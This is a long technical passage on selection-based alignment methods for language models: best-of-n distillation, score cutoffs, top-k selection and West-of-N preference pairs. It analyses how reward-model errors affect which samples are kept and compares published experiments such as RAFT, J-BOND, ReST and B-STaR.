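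Best-of-n distillation doesn't protect against a wrong ranking. The top answer gets the same boost whether it leads by 50 points or by 0.01, so when several candidates are nearly tied, small errors decide which one the model imitates. Methods that use the size of the score would treat those candidates almost alike. Dong and colleagues hypothesise that ranking makes RAFT more robust to reward noise, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their reward is harder to exploit. Both may be right about outliers, but in the normal noise model with a reliability of 0.5, a quarter of random pairs are in the wrong order, and methods that rely on the order can't correct this.

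A reward model can also rank answers well on average and still misrank the top ones. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves this with a reward model that gives the same maximum score to a small group of answers. Few random pairs fall entirely inside this group, so the reward model's pairwise error rate is tiny. But if nearly all the true reward belongs to a part of the group that best-of-n seldom picks, the loss of expected reward can be arbitrarily large.

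### How the methods compare

The table lists the main comparisons. DPO (direct preference optimisation) and its variant IPO train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO.

| Method | Model and number of candidates | Compared with | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | LLaMA-7B, 32 candidates, repeated | PPO | Score of 2.29, against 2.08 and 2.16 for two PPO models | Training reward model; also GPT-4 and people, on 100 prompts |
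| J-BOND | Gemma 7B, n = 2, repeated | REINFORCE at four penalty strengths | Higher score at the same KL than all four | Training reward model |
| Variational best-of-N, film reviews | GPT-2, N from 1 to 512 | Top-1 fine-tuning, PPO, DPO, BoNBoN | Supplied 50% of the best trade-offs between win rate and KL; DPO supplied 42% | Training classifier |
| Variational best-of-N, summaries | Pythia-2.8B, N = 100 | PPO, DPO, BoNBoN | Beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5; about equal at 0.75 and 1 | Separate, larger reward model |
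| BoNBoN | Pythia-2.8B, n = 8 | Top-1 fine-tuning, DPO, IPO | Win rate of about 85%; rivals with similar win rates nearly doubled answer length | The reward model that picked the data |

Most of these results show that a method raises the score it trained on, but over-optimisation raises that score too. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by definition, because they treat the selecting reward model as the truth. Their 85% is close to the 88.9% that exact best-of-8 would achieve. This is good evidence that BoNBoN imitates top-1 selection, but it doesn't show what happens when the reward model selects the wrong sample.

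GPT-4 and seven human raters judged two of the comparisons. GPT-4 preferred RAFT's answers to the first PPO model's by 65 to 32 and to the second's by 69 to 28. The human raters also preferred RAFT to the first PPO model, by 66 to 14, but their 44 to 32 preference for RAFT over the second could easily be chance. Dong and colleagues trained the full model with RAFT, but to save memory they trained only a small set of added weights with PPO.

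The summarisation result is the best test of distillation on noisy scores, though the judge and the training reward model both come from the Pythia family and may make the same mistakes. The comparison with PPO is less convincing. Amini and colleagues describe PPO's penalty weight of 0.05 as equivalent to N = 100, but the formula in their appendix gives N = 21, so a PPO run with a different weight might have closed the gap.

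The two teams also report conflicting results for BoNBoN. In Gui and colleagues' experiments it beat every method except best-of-n itself, but in the film review experiment it supplied only 4% of the best trade-offs between win rate and KL, and on summaries it fell far behind at higher temperatures. No shared benchmark settles the disagreement. In both teams' experiments, exact best-of-n outperformed the methods that imitate it, and plain fine-tuning on winners was the least efficient of those methods.

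Google has used distillation outside these experiments, training the Gemma 1.1 models with J-BOND. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version outperformed a Mistral model of the same size on safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in much more than this step. Selection also suits the image generators that Anil and colleagues study, because it limits their KL divergence, which is intractable to compute, without requiring its value. Other work has tried to speed up repeated distillation, including *Faster WIND*, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites.

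### Repeated rounds and the effective N

The best of two samples from a best-of-2 model is the best of four samples from the original model. M rounds of perfect best-of-n distillation produce the best-of-$n^M$ distribution, so ten rounds with n = 2 give best-of-1,024. Sessa and colleagues build J-BOND on this identity. At each step the model learns to imitate the best of two samples from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of its own recent weights. In their summarisation experiment, reward levelled off for models trained on a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16, while repeated distillation with n = 2 or n = 4 kept improving it, with about the same reward for a given KL.

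Real training can fall far short of what the identity implies. If each round were perfect, ten rounds of RAFT with 32 candidates would amount to about best-of-$10^{15}$, but Dong and colleagues' model didn't even match best-of-32.

The identity also requires every round to rank answers the same way. If the same reward model scores every round, it overrates the same answers each time, and the error compounds exactly as fast as the improvement. Retraining the reward model between rounds would stop the error from compounding, provided the new model doesn't make the same mistakes.

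Sessa and colleagues add a KL penalty to slow the drift, but it ties the model to the moving anchor and not to the model it started from. The difference is large. Suppose that each round minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \| \text{best-of-}n)$ plus γ times the penalty, and that the training is perfect. If m is the effective N so far, the next round changes it to

- $m\left(1 + \frac{n-1}{1+\gamma}\right)$ with a penalty toward the moving anchor;
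- $\frac{nm + \gamma}{1+\gamma}$ with a penalty toward the starting model.

The first expression grows by a constant factor forever, while the second levels off at γ/(γ + 1 − n) if γ is greater than n − 1. The table shows both for n = 2, along with the share of exploits if the starting model produces them 1% of the time, as in the earlier example.

| Penalty | Effective N after 5 rounds | Effective N after 10 rounds | Exploits after 10 rounds |
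|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 1,024 | over 99% |
| Toward the moving anchor, γ = 1 | 7.6 | 58 | 44% |
| Toward the starting model, γ = 1 | 3.5 | 6 | 6% |
| Toward the starting model, γ = 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2% |

Sessa and colleagues present J-BOND's lack of a fixed amount of regularisation as an advantage. In practice, the developer then controls how hard to select by choosing when to stop training, and has to make that choice by checking answers with a judge other than the training reward model.

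Anchoring to the starting model holds back good answers as much as answers that exploit the reward model. With an effective N of 2, the average score can rise by only 0.56 standard deviations. Dong and colleagues tried anchoring in RAFT by subtracting β ln(q/p) from each score before ranking, which lowers the scores of answers that have become more common since the start. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 reduced the drift and lowered the final score from 2.14 to 2.03, with little effect on fluency or variety. They measured the score with the training reward model, so we can't tell whether the lost 0.11 was real quality or inflation.

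### Training for the best of k samples

Best-of-n distillation is designed for a model that will answer each question once. For hard mathematics or programming, a developer may prefer to sample several answers and submit the best, and a model trained to give one good answer is not ideal for this.

Suppose a problem calls for method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time, and the model can't tell which one it needs. With one attempt, its best strategy is to always use A, which succeeds 60% of the time. With two attempts, always using A still succeeds 60% of the time, but choosing A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise on each attempt succeeds 76% of the time. This mixed strategy succeeds only 52% of the time on a single attempt.

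Training on the max@k objective directly maximises the expected score of the best of k samples. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient for this objective, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on a transformed reward. The transformation can be viewed as crediting each sample with the amount by which it raised the maximum, so the best sample's reward is its lead over the second best and the others get zero.

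*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) shows the trade-off with Llama and Qwen models on five sets of mathematics problems. Increasing the training k from 2 to 4 consistently lowered the share of problems solved in one attempt and raised the share solved at least once in many attempts, such as 256. Training for more attempts also takes more data. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that learning for max@k is k times more demanding than classical reinforcement learning.

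Unlike best-of-n distillation, max@k training depends on the size of the scores. This does no harm when a checker can mark an answer right or wrong. But with a learned reward model, an answer that the model greatly overrates would score far above the second best, and the update would reinforce it in proportion to that gap.

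## Score thresholds and top-k sets: what happens when more samples are kept

Best-of-n distillation trains on one answer per prompt. Keeping several answers, either the top k or all those above a score cutoff, gives more training data from the same sampling. Unlike top-k selection, a cutoff is vulnerable to score errors that affect every answer to a prompt equally.

### When the reward model misjudges a whole prompt

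Add a third term to the noise model:

$$s = r + b + e$$

Here b is the reward model's error shared by all candidate answers to a prompt. It doesn't affect how those answers rank against each other, but it does affect comparisons between answers to different prompts.

Suppose the true reward r, the prompt-level error b and the answer-level error e are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer accepts the top eighth of all answers, pooled across prompts. The accepted answers score 2.85 above average. A third of that advantage, 0.95, is true reward. Another third comes from prompts that the reward model overrates, and the rest comes from errors on individual answers. Without b, the same cutoff would gain 1.16 in true reward. Top-1 of 8 gains 1.01 with or without b, so prompt-level errors of this size make the cutoff slightly worse than top-1.

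| Error on the prompt | Share of its answers accepted | Chance that none of eight draws passes | True advantage over the prompt's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.56 |
| +1 | 24% | 11% | 0.91 |
| 0 | 8% | 52% | 1.32 |
| −1 | 1.7% | 87% | 1.75 |

A prompt that the reward model overrates by one point supplies 14 times as many training answers as one that it underrates by one point. The few answers accepted for the underrated prompt are excellent compared with its other answers, but they make up a tiny part of the data.

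The same problem arises if b is a real difference in difficulty. The kept answers then have a higher average true reward because most come from easy prompts, but the model already answers those prompts well. It can learn only the gap between the kept answers and the ones it would have given anyway, which still averages 0.95.

Gulcehre and colleagues raise this problem in an appendix on ReST, noting that a single cutoff for all source sentences may leave the harder ones with no training data. One of their remedies is to keep the candidates that score above a given percentile for their source sentence. With a fixed number of candidates per sentence, this is top-k selection, and b has no effect on it.

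Another remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean score before applying a common cutoff. Eight candidates give only a rough estimate of the mean, but in the example the cutoff then gains 1.09, which recovers most of the drop from 1.16. Also dividing by the spread of the scores corrects for prompts on which the reward model exaggerates differences, but it erases real differences between prompts in how much their answers vary.

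The same appendix tests a cutoff between the mean and the highest score for each source sentence:

$$\tau = \gamma\, s_{\max} + (1-\gamma)\, s_{\text{mean}}$$

On Lambert's matrix of five prompts and four answers, γ = 0.5 keeps exactly the top-1 answers, while γ = 0.2 keeps nine answers, one from prompt 2 and two from each of the others. Adding 0.3 to every score for prompt 5 changed the selection under a single cutoff, but it has no effect here because that prompt's mean and maximum rise by the same amount.

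A cap on the number of answers per prompt is simpler. It keeps easy prompts from dominating the data, but it doesn't help prompts left with no answers.

Per-prompt rules also have a drawback. Top-k always keeps k answers, even if all of them are wrong. A pooled cutoff can reject every answer to a prompt, which may be the right decision if the model can't yet handle that prompt. A developer can combine the two by keeping only the top-k answers that also score above a low minimum shared by all prompts.

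### Cutoffs that tighten during training

ReST raises its reward cutoff in steps. Gulcehre and colleagues tested it on machine translation, using a learned reward model that rates translations without a human reference. They rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and took their cutoffs from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. These are score values, not quantiles.

The German-to-English experiment used 100 candidates per sentence, 16 million in all, and all five cutoffs. The Chinese-to-English experiment used 25 candidates per sentence and four cutoffs, and the one on an internal English-to-Chinese set used 1,000 candidates per sentence and two cutoffs. Each step fine-tuned the latest model for 500,000 updates on the candidates that passed the cutoff, then kept the checkpoint with the best reward-model score. Human translations that passed the same cutoff stayed in the training data to keep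 the model from drifting too far.

The first cutoff has to be above the average score of the current answers. If the model then learns to imitate the accepted answers, its average score must rise, but whether its true reward also rises depends on the reward model's errors.

With unlimited data and perfect imitation, gradually raising the score threshold would make no difference. Every step filters the same batch of candidates, so the target at the last step is that batch cut at 0.99, whatever the earlier thresholds were. The looser steps can help only because real data and training are limited. They let the model learn from millions of decent translations before it moves on to a small set of very good ones, which it would quickly overfit. Training a control on the strictest set from the start, for the same total number of updates, would show how much this helps.

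| German to English | Average score (0–100) | Samples used |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 | 16 million |
| Adding the model's own samples, unfiltered | 71.9 | 16 million |
| One batch, four filtered steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| Two batches, three filtered steps on the second | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

Adding the model's own unfiltered samples raised the score by one point, and the filtered steps added 5.9 more. Sampling a second batch from the improved model added another 5.3 points here but only 0.8 on the internal set. The reward model that did the filtering also produced all of these scores. When Gulcehre and colleagues took human ratings into account, they concluded that one batch was best, even though the score kept rising with more.

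The reward model's scores seem to have been unreliable in at least two ways. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score. The scores also varied much more among translations that people rated poorly, probably because the model's training data consisted mostly of good translations.

When a reward model's errors vary more on bad samples than on good ones, raising the cutoff can increase the share of bad samples among those kept. Suppose good translations have a true reward of +1 and bad ones −1, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 for good translations and 2 for bad ones. A cutoff at 1 accepts 50% of the good translations and 16% of the bad. A cutoff at 2 accepts 2.3% of the good and 6.7% of the bad. Top-1 selection from a large batch has the same weakness.

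The per-sentence rules did about as well as the common cutoff, so keeping more samples for some sentences than for others seems to have done little harm in this experiment. With 100 candidates per sentence, moderate cutoffs probably left few sentences with no samples.

### Cutoffs that the developer re-tunes every round

In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose a new cutoff before each round and found that it should loosen over the rounds. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on competition mathematics problems with known answers. Each solution got 1 point if its final answer was correct and 0 if not, plus a score from a noisy process reward model, which rates every step of a solution. They used the lowest step score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

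To choose the cutoff, they used a "balance score". If a rule selects n solutions to a problem and n′ of them are correct and distinct, the problem's balance score is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

where n* is the number of correct solutions the developer wants per problem, six in this experiment. The first factor penalises keeping too few correct solutions and the second penalises letting in wrong ones. Keeping two solutions, both correct, gives 0.33, and keeping all 64 candidates when 16 are correct gives 0.25. Keeping eight with six correct gives 0.75. The limit of 1 on the first factor acts as a cap, since solutions beyond the sixth earn nothing extra.

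Before each of nine rounds, Zeng and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs and sampling temperatures on 600 training problems and used the pair with the highest average balance score. The temperature started at 0.5 and settled around 1.1. The cutoff started at 0 and was −0.1 from the second round on. Every method trained for 500 steps per round, so a looser cutoff didn't lead to more training.

| Setting | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Competition mathematics (MATH), % correct |
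|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 and cutoff 0 throughout | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Temperature 1.1 and cutoff −0.1 throughout | 40.4 | 18.2 |
| Only the cutoff re-tuned | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Only the temperature re-tuned | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Both re-tuned | 53.8 | 27.8 |

Re-tuning the cutoff alone helped a little. On MATH it gained seven more correct answers out of 500, which could easily be chance. Re-tuning the temperature did more, and on GSM8K it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Elsewhere the combined method's GSM8K result is 53.1, which would mean the cutoff added nothing. The loose settings that worked in late rounds did worst when used from the start, though that run changed both the temperature and the cutoff.

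It isn't clear why loosening the cutoff raised the balance score. Under the published formula, a correct solution scores at least 0, so lowering the cutoff from 0 to −0.1 adds only wrong solutions and any correct ones that got the lowest possible process score. Either many correct solutions got that process score or the code differs from the formula.

ReST and B-STaR give seemingly opposite advice because they apply their cutoffs to different data. ReST repeatedly filters one fixed batch, so a higher cutoff always means stricter selection. B-STaR draws new candidates from a model that keeps improving, so a fixed cutoff accepts more and more of them. If a cutoff accepts the top eighth of a model's answers and the average score then rises by one standard deviation, the same cutoff accepts 44%. To keep the selected fraction constant across rounds, a developer has to raise the cutoff or use a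 quantile.

Computing the balance score requires knowing which solutions are correct, so a developer with only a learned reward model can't use it to tune a cutoff without human labels.

### Why more answers might help

In the normal noise model, looser selection lowers the true gain and the inflation in the same proportion, so the case for keeping more answers depends on other effects, and three are plausible.

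Keeping four answers per prompt instead of one gives the model about four times as much text to learn from, which matters most when prompts are scarce.

Keeping more samples also protects against a mis-scored answer. With eight candidates and a reliability of 0.5, the top-scored answer is truly worse than the model's average answer for one prompt in nine (11%). Keeping the top two raises the share of worse-than-average answers in the data to 17%, but both kept answers are worse than average for only 3% of prompts.

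Which figure matters depends on how the model learns. If it mostly learns general habits across prompts, the 17% figure matters and top-2 is worse. If it partly memorises what to say about each topic, the 3% figure matters, because a prompt whose only example is a bad answer does lasting damage.

Keeping more samples can also add variety. Training on a single answer to each prompt may teach the model only one way to respond, leaving less to choose from in the next round of selection. But top-k doesn't guarantee variety. A reward model tends to give similar answers similar scores, so the top four may be four versions of the same answer.

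### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The usual comparison, between top-1 of 8 and top-4 of 8 on the same prompts, changes the strictness of selection, the amount of data and its variety together, and often the number of training steps too. The table shows a better design, in which all five arms train for the same number of steps.

| Arm | Prompts | Draws per prompt | Rule | Answers kept | Share kept | Mean score gain (standard deviations) |
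|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 8 | Top-1 | 1,000 | 1/8 | 1.42 |
| B | 1,000 | 32 | Split into four groups of 8, top-1 of each | 4,000 | 1/8 | 1.42 |
| C | 1,000 | 32 | Top-4 | 4,000 | 1/8 | 1.58 |
| D | 4,000 | 8 | Top-1 | 4,000 | 1/8 | 1.42 |
| E | 1,000 | 8 | Top-4 | 4,000 | 1/2 | 0.73 |

Arms A and B draw their answers from the same distribution, so any advantage B has comes from having more answers per prompt. D has as many answers as B but spreads them over more prompts. If D does better than B, a developer should collect more prompts before keeping more answers to each. E follows the usual practice of accepting weaker answers to get more of them.

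The developer could isolate the effect of mis-scoring by rerunning A and B, using the more accurate gold reward model to select answers. If B's lead shrinks, protection against mis-scored answers explains the difference. To isolate the effect of variety, the developer could add a version of B whose four answers per prompt are as similar as possible.

Either people or a reward model not used for selection must do the judging, and each arm needs several runs. The developer should also match the total length of the training answers, because a reward model that scores long answers higher would otherwise give the stricter arm more text.

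### Evidence on quantity: filtering problems by agreement

Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, varied how much data a filter keeps. The filter uses neither a reward model nor a correctness check. They sampled 15 programs per problem from a code model, ran them on test inputs without knowing the correct outputs, and grouped the programs that behaved identically. If the programs fall into many groups, the model is uncertain how to solve the problem.

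They measured this scatter with entropy, which is 0 if all 15 programs agree and $\ln 15 \approx 2.7$ if each behaves differently. They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and dropped problems with zero entropy, which offer nothing to compare, as well as problems above a cutoff. If the largest entropy in the data is 2.7, a 10–5 split has a rescaled entropy of 0.24 and three groups of five have 0.41, so a cutoff of 0.3 would keep the first problem and drop the second.

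For each remaining problem, researchers in one study treated the program whose behaviour agreed most with the others as the preferred program and trained on preference pairs. When they lowered the cutoff from 1.0 to 0.1 on a 6.7-billion-parameter model, coding performance rose until the cutoff reached 0.3 and then declined.

This peak has a different cause from the one in best-of-n sampling, where stricter selection picks answers that the reward model overrates. Here, the data got cleaner as the filter tightened, with the share of pairs that had a correct winner and a wrong loser rising steadily from about 15% to over 60%. But the number of such pairs fell, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline after the peak to the loss of quantity and diversity. The sweep can't separate these two effects because a tighter cutoff reduces both.

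The best cutoff also depends on the model. The cutoffs chosen on a separate validation set were 0.3 for two models and 0.55 for a stronger one, which presumably approaches more problems coherently.

They also compared four uncertainty measures, using each to choose the same number of training examples and training on each set in the same way. Whether self-training helped or hurt depended on the measure. The base model averaged 61.6% across the benchmarks. Choosing problems by their programs' behaviour raised the average to 63.3%, while two measures based on the model's own confidence lowered it to 60.6% and 60.4%.

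Fine-tuning on the selected answer for every problem, with no filter, was the worst option. It lowered the average score of all three models tested by 2% to 7% in relative terms. If a model can't solve a problem, even its selected answer can be a bad training example.

### Evidence on variety: correct answers that differ

With a correctness check, the natural rule is to keep every correct answer. *Beyond Human Data* gives a theoretical basis for this by describing self-training as expectation-maximisation, which alternates between weighting the data and refitting the model. The weight of each sampled answer depends on how likely it is to earn a high reward. If the reward is either 1 or 0, every correct answer gets the same weight and every wrong one gets none. Alternating the two steps never lowers a bound on the log-probability of success.

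In theory, this leaves the balance between correct methods unchanged. A model that used method A for 60% of its correct solutions and method B for 40% would still do so after training. In practice, the solutions can become less varied. Zeng and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions with online self-training that filtered by final answer only. The self-trained model solved more MATH problems in one attempt (23.0% against 17.0%) but fewer in 32 attempts (57.2% against 60.8%). Adding the process reward model to the filter raised the 32-attempt figure to 62.6%. They hypothesise that the reward model selects high-quality solutions that would be outnumbered by routine ones if only the final answer were checked.

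Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, directly tested the effect of variety among solutions. They kept only correct solutions and chose among them without a learned reward model. They described each solution by the order and type of its reasoning steps, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result. From one pool they built two training sets of the same size, one with solutions that varied widely by this description and one with similar solutions.

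One experiment fine-tuned the same model on a diverse set and a less diverse one, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. They were tested on types of puzzle absent from the fine-tuning data, with eight attempts at each puzzle. At 7 billion parameters, the share of puzzles solved at least once was 16.9 percentage points higher for the version trained on the diverse set. That version solved 1,133 puzzles that the other missed, compared with 53 the other way round. These were single runs, but the gap is large.

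The advantage was smaller when one model wrote every candidate solution, which is closer to self-training. It then ranged from 3.4 to 6.2 points across three training set sizes, averaged over ten mathematics benchmarks.

Their explanation concerns how the later training learns. The reinforcement learning method samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt. With success probability p and a group of G answers, the chance of a mixed result is

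$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Two models can have the same 50% accuracy but differ in how often a group of eight samples for one prompt contains both correct and incorrect answers. A model that always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest produces no such mixed groups, while a model with an even chance on every prompt produces them over 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on the diverse set, 54.7% of 64 mathematics training prompts gave mixed results, compared with 46.9% for the similar set. This difference of five prompts gives only weak support for the explanation.

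The contrast between spread-out and clustered solutions is more extreme than the one between top-1 and top-k, and a random choice of correct solutions would fall somewhere between spread-out and clustered. On three public collections of solutions, the diverse rule also beat random selection and the other automatic rules tested. These results suggest that a developer who keeps several answers should choose them for being different as well as for scoring well. They don't show that keeping more answers helps, since both arms kept the same number.

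Zhang et al. mention two earlier results on this question. Yuan et al. (2023) improved mathematical reasoning by adding distinct correct solutions to each problem, which increased both the amount and the variety of data. Ju et al. (2025) kept the number of examples fixed but drew them from divergent solutions to fewer problems, and the advantage of doing so persisted after reinforcement learning. This result favours arm B over arm D in the design above, at least for mathematics with checked answers.

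### Evidence on mis-scored samples: dropping the outliers

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with reinforcement learning, using a learned reward model throughout. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model produce near-identical pictures. One part of their method discards samples whose reward is far from the others. For each prompt, they generated twice as many images as they needed and trained on the half whose rewards were closest together.

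One rule keeps a half of the images whose rewards are close together, while the opposite rule keeps a half whose rewards vary widely. Both give the same amount of training data. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, the first rule gave 9% to 31% more diversity than the second at the same reward, depending on the measure, and 38% more reward at the same diversity.

The experiment wasn't designed to test whether ignoring the very highest scores helps, although its result seems to support doing so. The rule removes unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. The training also uses every image in the group, pushing the model toward the better ones and away from the worse ones, whereas self-training only imitates the kept samples. Liu and colleagues explain the benefit by noting that a large gap in reward turns into a much larger gap in probability, but top-1 and top-k selection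 ignore the size of reward gaps.

The same reward model supplied the training signal and scored the results, so this comparison wouldn't show whether some top-scoring images were overrated. Repeating it with people rating the final images, and with an extra arm that kept a random half of the samples, would show whether removing outliers protects against errors in the reward model.

### Reward-selected answers against random ones

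A gain after self-training may not come from the reward model's choices, because fine-tuning a model on its own answers can change it even without selection. In ReST, unfiltered samples gave a one-point gain. Lambert's textbook comes with code for an experiment that controls for this on GSM8K, where responses are judged by whether the final answer matches the known one.

The code generates and scores one set of answers and reuses it for four training runs:

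- the highest-scored answer to each prompt;
- a random answer to each prompt;
- the K highest-scored answers in the whole pool;
- K random answers from the whole pool.

The reader compares the first run with the second and the third with the fourth. If the reward-selected run doesn't beat the random run it is paired with, either the reward model or the candidates supplied no useful signal. The chapter suggests repeating the runs with more candidates, a different k or a smaller language model, but reports no results.

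The per-prompt pair is a clean test because both runs contain one answer to every prompt. The pooled pair is harder to interpret because K random answers spread roughly evenly over the prompts, while the K highest-scored ones cluster on prompts whose answers tend to score highly. A difference between those runs could come from better answers or from a different mix of prompts. A fifth run would separate the two explanations by randomly choosing as many answers from each prompt as the pooled top K took.

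These controls don't compare top-1 with top-k either, but the same code could run that comparison. Its final check uses correct answers, so inflated reward model scores couldn't make a bad selection rule look good.

### Results that favour strict selection

A side experiment in ReST comes closest to directly comparing different values of k with a learned reward model. Gulcehre and colleagues sampled 100 German-to-English candidates per sentence, so keeping those above the 90th percentile left about ten. They found that performance rose with the percentile threshold, with only small gains beyond the 90th.

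If scores were normal, the best ten of 100 would average 1.73 standard deviations above the mean and the single best would average 2.51, so going from ten answers to one should have brought another large gain. The plateau could mean that the loss of data offset the benefit of stricter selection, or that the scores were already close to their ceiling. The result gives no reason to keep more than ten in 100, and little reason to keep far fewer. As before, the reward model that selected the answers also judged the results, which would tend to make stricter selection look better.

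Other results also favor stricter selection. Dong and colleagues' RAFT scored higher with 32 candidates per prompt than with 8, keeping one answer in both cases. The code model's performance improved as its filter tightened over most of the range, and B-STaR performed better with its stricter fixed setting than with its looser one. Theory gives limited support, since the top-scored candidate is the best single choice when errors are independent and normal.

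| Experiment | What decided which samples to keep | What differed | Same amount of training data | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulcehre and colleagues, percentiles | Learned reward model | Share kept per sentence | No | The same reward model |
| Zeng and colleagues | Answer check plus learned process reward model | Cutoff and temperature in each round | Same number of steps | Answer check |
| Zhang and colleagues, code | Agreement between programs | Which problems stayed | Not in the sweep | Program tests |
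| Liu and colleagues | Learned reward model | Similar or widely varying rewards | Yes | The same reward model, plus diversity measures |
| Zhang and colleagues, reasoning | Correctness check, then variety | Diverse or similar solutions | Yes | Correctness checks |

None of these experiments varied the number of answers kept per prompt under a learned reward model while also holding the amount of data fixed and using an independent judge. Only two matched the amount of data, and both kept the same number of samples in each arm, so they provide evidence about which answers to keep but not how many.

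## West-of-N: training pairs from the best and worst samples

Every rule so far uses scored candidates to choose answers to imitate, but the same candidates can also be paired for comparison. A West-of-N pair (the name joins "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N") takes the highest-scored of N answers as the winner and the lowest-scored as the loser. Pace and colleagues used such pairs to train a better reward model, and other developers train the language model on them directly.

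### The algorithm

1. Train a base preference model on existing comparisons, usually from human raters.
2. Take prompts without comparisons and sample N answers to each from the language model.
3. For each prompt, find the pair of answers that the base model is most confident about ordering. If the base model gives each answer a score, these are the highest- and lowest-scored answers.
4. Optionally, drop the pairs about which the base model is least confident, or the pairs of answers that the language model would rarely write.
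5. Train a new reward model on the original comparisons and the new pairs together.

No human labels the new pairs, so they add no information about human preferences. The new reward model can still improve, because it trains on the kind of answers it will later score and because the base model's uncorrelated errors partly cancel out over many prompts. It also inherits any systematic bias in the base model.

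In most of Pace and colleagues' experiments, the base model read two answers side by side and picked the better one. Such models can be more accurate than models that score one answer at a time, because they don't have to fit every preference onto a single scale. Comparing every pair among 64 answers would take 2,016 comparisons, so the researchers ran a knockout tournament that takes 94. The first-round winners compete for best and the first-round losers for worst. The new reward model scores answers one at a time, as reinforcement learning requires.

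### Why the extremes are easier to label

Suppose the base model's scores follow the normal noise model with a reliability of 0.5, and true reward has a standard deviation of 1. If two answers' scores differ by g, their true rewards differ by g/2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The higher-scored answer is therefore better with probability Φ(g/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

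This probability averages 75% over random pairs. The best and worst of eight answers score on average 2.01 above and 2.01 below the mean, and at that gap of 4.03 the probability is Φ(2.01), or 98%. The gap varies between prompts, and narrower gaps lower the probability more than wider ones raise it, so the average over all best-and-worst pairs is about 96%.

Because the pair is selected by score, the base model overrates the winner by 1.01 on average and underrates the loser by as much, so half of the score gap is error. A larger score gap still makes the order more reliable, because the true gap grows with it while the uncertainty around the true gap stays the same. Training uses only the order of the pair, so the inflated gap does no harm here.

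The last column of the table uses the earlier example in which raters don't care about length but the score rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation of extra length.

| Pair | Average true gap | Label correct | Winner is the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 0.80 | 75% | 62% |
| Best and random other, N = 8 | 1.15 | 83% | 66% |
| Best and worst, N = 8 | 2.01 | 96% | 77% |
| Best and random other, N = 64 | 1.68 | 91% | 73% |
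| Best and worst, N = 64 | 3.31 | 99.9% | 89% |

Near-ties are much harder to label. The best and second-best of eight answers are in the right order only about 65% of the time.

The length column shows the drawback of easy pairs. With N = 64, a reward model that only counted words would agree with 89% of the labels, even though raters place no value on length. A model that can measure quality as easily as length would learn both in the same proportion as the base model. If quality is harder to measure, training puts little pressure on the model to learn it, because length alone already fits most of the labels. Mixing in human comparisons helps, since in this example the longer answer wins only half of them.

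### What the theorem guarantees

Pace and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $P^*(y \succ y')$ be the true probability that answer y is preferred to y′, and let $P_\theta$ be the base model's estimate of it. If the estimate is within ε of the truth for every prompt and every pair of answers, then as N goes to infinity, the label on the West-of-N pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which is 90% when ε = 0.05.

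The proof is one chain of inequalities, which holds for any two answers y and y′:

$$P^*(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) \ge P_\theta(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) - \varepsilon \ge P_\theta(y \succ y') - \varepsilon \ge P^*(y \succ y') - 2\varepsilon$$

The outer steps use the error bound. The middle step holds because the algorithm picks the pair with the highest $P_\theta$. The proof then maximizes the right-hand side over y and y′ and sets the largest value of $P^*$ to 1.

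This final step assumes that some pair has a preference probability of 1, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, no finite difference in reward gives a probability of 1. If the widest true gap between a model's answers to a prompt is two points, the largest $P^*$ is 88%, and the guarantee with ε = 0.05 is 78%. The language model must also be able to generate both answers, since sampling can't find them otherwise. If a model's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, the guarantee drops below 50%.

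The error bound is the more serious restriction, because ε is the largest error on any pair, and a base model with a small average error can still be very wrong on some pairs. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a plain correct answer to a fluent wrong one, while the base model gives the wrong one a 95% chance of winning. Then ε is at least 0.85, and the guarantee is negative. As N grows, the probability of sampling any such answer that the language model can write approaches 1. The theorem therefore assumes that the failure hard selection is most likely to cause does not occur.

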